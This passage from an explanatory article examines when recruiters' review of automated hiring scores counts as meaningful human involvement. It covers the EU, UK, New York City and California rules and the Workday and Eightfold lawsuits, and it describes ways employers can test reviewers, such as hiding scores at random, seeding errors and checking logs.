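The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed it further in a credit case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (Case C-634/21, 2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The agency calculated the probability that people would meet their payments, and lenders used the result. The lender could say that it made the decision, and SCHUFA could say that it only supplied a number. The court held that calculating the number is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

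The judgment rested on a finding that, in practice, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases" (paragraph 48, cited in Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court also worried that if only the bank's act counted as a decision, the companies could get round Article 22 by splitting the work between them, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains. People would then also lose their right to meaningful information about the logic behind the score. For the woman with the 60, that information might reveal that the software counted three years of experience.

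Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an applicant doesn't have to object before it applies.

The recruiter who never opens a low scorer's CV probably fails this test, since a low score leads to rejection every time and the recruiter considers nothing else. The recruiter who reads every CV has a better case, but a perfect record of agreement with the scores will look suspicious. Yet two careful judges of the same CVs will often agree without either relying on the other, as Shu's control group did with anchors it never saw. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice, which remains unsettled.

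Applying the SCHUFA ruling to hiring also goes further than the court did. The company SCHUFA scored people on its own account, whereas many hiring vendors process data on an employer's instructions. Where the vendor acts only for the employer, it is simpler to ask whether the employer's own decision was solely automated.

### The UK's version

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The UK restricts solely automated decisions less than the EU does. Employers can generally make them unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, but they must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene.

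A recruiter who doesn't read the applications would probably fail the UK test for meaningful human review, like the manager in the ICO's case study who only glanced at red-marked candidates.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include tools for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (which the article names) and "disregard, override or reverse the output". Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

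None of this applies to hiring yet. A 2026 amendment moved the date for employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. The amendment also clarifies a grace period for older systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Broadly, a system already on the market by the deadline is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly.

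Article 14 sets no minimum number of overrides. Software with a working override button, clear documentation and a warning about automation bias might satisfy it even if one employer's recruiter never presses the button. The recruiter's habits would then raise the question of whether the employer's training and staffing met Article 26. An employer that gives a recruiter two and a half hours to review 200 applications would struggle to show that they did.

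### New York City and California

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, a score does this when the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

The recruiter who rejects candidates straight from the list is relying on the score alone, so the law applies. It is harder to tell whether the law applies to the one who reads every CV, because the rules don't explain how to measure the weight a recruiter actually gives a criterion. An employer might record the score as one of five equal factors while its anchored recruiter gives it a weight of 0.75.

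An employer covered by the law must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The law does not give the woman who scored 60 a right to a human reviewer.

California has two sets of rules, and they treat human review in opposite ways. The state's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Employers already using it for hiring must comply by 1 January 2027. A business escapes these rules if a person is sufficiently involved, and the text defines that more precisely than any of the laws above. The reviewer must:

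- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse it, along with any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

A recruiter who never opens a CV fails the second condition, but one who reads everything and always agrees with the software can pass all three. An employer that fails must give notice before using the software, answer requests for information about how it was used, and offer an opt-out unless an exception applies. One exception covers hiring tools that work for their purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate.

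California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, cover any system that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. They apply to both recruiters, so an employer can't avoid a discrimination claim by showing that someone read the CVs. State rules in this area change quickly. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before the original took effect, according to National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

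| Law | Recruiter who never opens low scorers' CVs | Recruiter who reads every CV and always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably an automated decision | Unclear |
| UK data protection law | Probably an automated decision | Probably a human decision |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Software may comply; employer's oversight is doubtful | Probably compliant |
| New York City | Covered; audit and notice required | Depends on the weight given to the score |
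| California privacy rules | Covered | Probably not covered |
| California civil rights rules | Covered | Covered |

These are interpretations of the texts, and no court has ruled on this recruiter. But the right-hand column depends heavily on facts that an employer would know only if it had recorded what the recruiter did.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers using Workday's software and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* describes one rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. The judge, Rita Lin, accepted the timing as a sign of automation.

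The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others, whatever anyone intended. Lin held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Workday would not be liable as the employers' agent if its software had only applied the employers' own criteria, as a spreadsheet does when it sorts applicants by age.

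Workday then argued that its software made no recommendations, because it couldn't reject anyone without some participation by the employer. Lin disagreed in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), writing that taking part in a decision is broader than rejecting people automatically. She allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them and the result wasn't a recommendation to hire. The employer also had to have seen that result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically. How much weight each employer gave the scores didn't matter at this stage.

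If the woman with the 60 were over 40 and the employer used Workday's AI, her score could therefore bring her into the case even if the recruiter had read her CV carefully. Her career gap might also matter, because in June 2026 Lin allowed a claim that the software picks up signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. She also let claims under California law proceed and dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

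Workday had also argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that Lin rejected this argument, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused to allow an immediate appeal.

Human review now matters more because the plaintiffs will eventually have to prove that the software caused the disparity. In November 2026, Workday opposed a class action and asked Judge Lin to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that the plaintiffs are challenging the tools, not individual recruiters' choices.

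According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday also points out that the plaintiffs reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applications end in rejection or silence. It would be more useful to compare how often each outcome occurred among similar applicants between the two groups of employers.

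Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### The Eightfold case

Two rejected applicants sued Eightfold, another hiring platform, in January 2026. *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* summarises their allegation that the company secretly scored applicants' "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. They argue that these scores are consumer reports, a legal category that includes background checks, and that Eightfold ignored the rules on disclosure, authorisation and disputes that apply to such reports. Eightfold replies that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

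The court has not decided any of this. Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* explains that Eightfold's motion to dismiss has been ready for a ruling since 9 July. No ruling appears to have followed.

Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports an allegation that the software assesses people before any human reads their applications. The legal claim doesn't depend on this. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer must give an applicant a copy of a consumer report before rejecting them wholly or partly because of it. The employer would have the same duty if a recruiter read the CV and rejected the applicant partly because of the score.

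If the plaintiffs are right, the woman who scored 60 could gain more from this law than from any right to human review. She would see the report before the rejection, and if it wrongly listed "three years of experience," she could dispute that herself. She knows her own work history and has more reason than the recruiter to check the report.

### Hiding the score at random

An employer can find out how much a score influences its recruiter by hiding the score for some applicants. Software randomly shows or hides the score for each application, and the same recruiter reviews both kinds in random order. The order is random because a list sorted by score would roughly reveal the hidden scores.

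In a hypothetical test, the software hides the scores of half of the 150 applicants who scored below 70. The recruiter advances 12 of the 75 applicants with hidden scores (16%) and two of the 75 with visible scores (3%). The difference is 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 23. Seeing the score evidently leads the recruiter to reject some people who would otherwise get interviews, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

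That result would be useful evidence of whether the employer "draws strongly" on the score, or of how much weight the score has under New York's rules. In a case like Mobley's, breaking the same comparison down by age or race could help to show whether the scores caused a disparity, provided the employer held the relevant data. According to Bot Mutiny, the plaintiffs' expert in Mobley did not analyse age because the data they had obtained didn't include it.

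The test doesn't show whether the influence was justified. The ten or so people who lost interviews may have been weak applicants whom the recruiter overrates when working alone. A second reviewer who knows neither the scores nor the first decisions could judge the same CVs to check this.

If the recruiter makes the same choices with and without scores, a zero override rate is much weaker evidence that the recruiter is simply following the scores. But the recruiter may read more carefully when there is no score to rely on, and the employer would need a record of reading time to notice.

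### Seeding errors

A seeded error is a wrong score inserted on purpose to see whether reviewers catch it. Suppose the employer prepares 100 test applications whose correct scores it has checked by hand, then gives 20 of them wrong scores. Some of the 20 repeat the misread career gap. In others, the software overrates an applicant, fails to recognise a foreign degree or misses an expired licence, so the test also covers omission errors.

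| Test applications | Number | Scores the recruiter changed | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong score | 20 | 6 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| Right score | 80 | 8 | 10% | 5% to 19% |

The recruiter caught six of the 20 seeded errors. The employer can be fairly confident that its recruiter misses many errors, but the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 14% to just over 50%. If the recruiter had caught 30 of 100 seeded errors, the interval would narrow to between 22% and 40%. If the recruiter had caught none of the 20, it would run from 0% to 16%.

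(These are Wilson intervals, which behave better than the usual textbook formula when numbers are small. They assume that each catch is independent. If the same mistake appears ten times, a recruiter who learns to spot it may catch all ten, and the real uncertainty is larger. The same problem arises if several recruiters of differing ability share the test.)

The row for right scores is necessary because a recruiter who changed every score would catch every error. It also lets the employer estimate how a recruiter would perform in ordinary use, where errors may be rarer. If 5% of 1,000 real scores were wrong, the recruiter in the test would correct 15 of the 50 wrong scores and wrongly change 95 of the 950 right ones. About 14% of the changes would correct errors, compared with 43% in the test.

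Small tests are particularly poor at showing improvement. Say the employer redesigns the screen, repeats the test with 20 new errors and sees the recruiter catch 11. The catch rate has risen from 30% to 55%, but the confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 50. With 100 errors in each test, the interval for the same rise would be about 11 to 37 points.

The employer should also decide beforehand what counts as catching an error. A recruiter might reach the right decision from the CV without noticing the software's error, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County could. It is worth recording both whether the decision was right and whether the recruiter corrected the false fact, because only a correction can lead to the software being fixed.

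None of the laws above sets a minimum catch rate. A rate near zero would make it very hard to call the review meaningful, whatever formal authority the recruiter has. A high rate wouldn't prove that the review meets the legal requirements, because a recruiter may spot every error in the test and still lack permission to stop a real rejection.

### Logs and the results of overrides

Checking logs costs less than running an experiment, and an auditor or regulator can request logs of past decisions. The most useful entries record whether the recruiter opened the CV before deciding, how long it stayed open, and whether a person or a timer triggered the rejection. If the log shows 150 rejections in ten minutes, the recruiter spent an average of four seconds on each, which is too little time to read a CV.

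Long reading times prove much less, not least because a recruiter who knows about the log can leave a CV open while making coffee.

The vendor may hold useful records too. In the Mobley case, Workday acknowledged that it can see which customers have switched on AI features and, with a customer's consent, what score its skills-matching tool gave an applicant. A regulator could compare those records with the employer's account of its process.

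An override rate alone doesn't show whether overrides help or harm, so the employer also has to check how they turn out. If the recruiter advances a low-scoring candidate, the employer can compare that candidate's interview result with those of other candidates, provided the interviewers don't know the score. If the recruiter rejects a high scorer, there is no interview result to compare, but a second reviewer can judge the application blind, mixed with others on which the recruiter and the software agreed. A better check is to interview a small random sample of the people the employer would otherwise have rejected. This requires extra interviews but provides results that the employer can't get from its own hires.

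Most employers will have too few overrides per vacancy to learn much from them, especially after separating factual corrections from differences of opinion, so they will need to pool overrides from several months.

### Keeping applicants out of harm's way

The employer should never put a wrong score on a live application. It should put deliberate errors only on invented applications, or on old ones that have been stripped of identifying details and whose applicants are no longer waiting for an answer. The software can mix these into the recruiter's ordinary queue so that they look real. It must keep them out of the ranking and the interview slots, where they could displace real applicants, and out of the automatic emails and any data the vendor uses to train its system.

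Running the whole test on a closed vacancy is safer still, but the recruiter will know that nothing is at stake and may behave differently. As a compromise, the employer can tell recruiters that test applications appear from time to time without saying which ones they are. Somebody outside the team keeps a list of the test applications and removes them before anyone draws up a shortlist. The employer should also promise to use the results to fix the process, because recruiters who expect punishment for each missed error may start changing scores at random.

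Testing also adds to reviewers' workload. A hundred test applications take five hours at three minutes each, and if that time comes out of the hours for real applicants, some real applications will go unread. Reviewers could more easily fit in ten a week over ten weeks.

Hiding scores is harder to do without harming applicants, because the test needs real applicants for the decisions to be real. Before sending any rejections, the employer can have a second person read every application the recruiter rejected, whether or not the recruiter saw the score, and interview anyone who was wrongly turned down. The employer should record the recruiter's original decisions before this second reading, because the test compares those decisions. The extra reading is expensive, so the employer may prefer to test only a few vacancies.

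If either test exposes a mistake that also affects real scores, such as the misread career gap, the employer should pause automatic rejections, look for other applicants affected by the mistake and reopen their applications. Some will have been rejected weeks earlier, and the job may already be filled.
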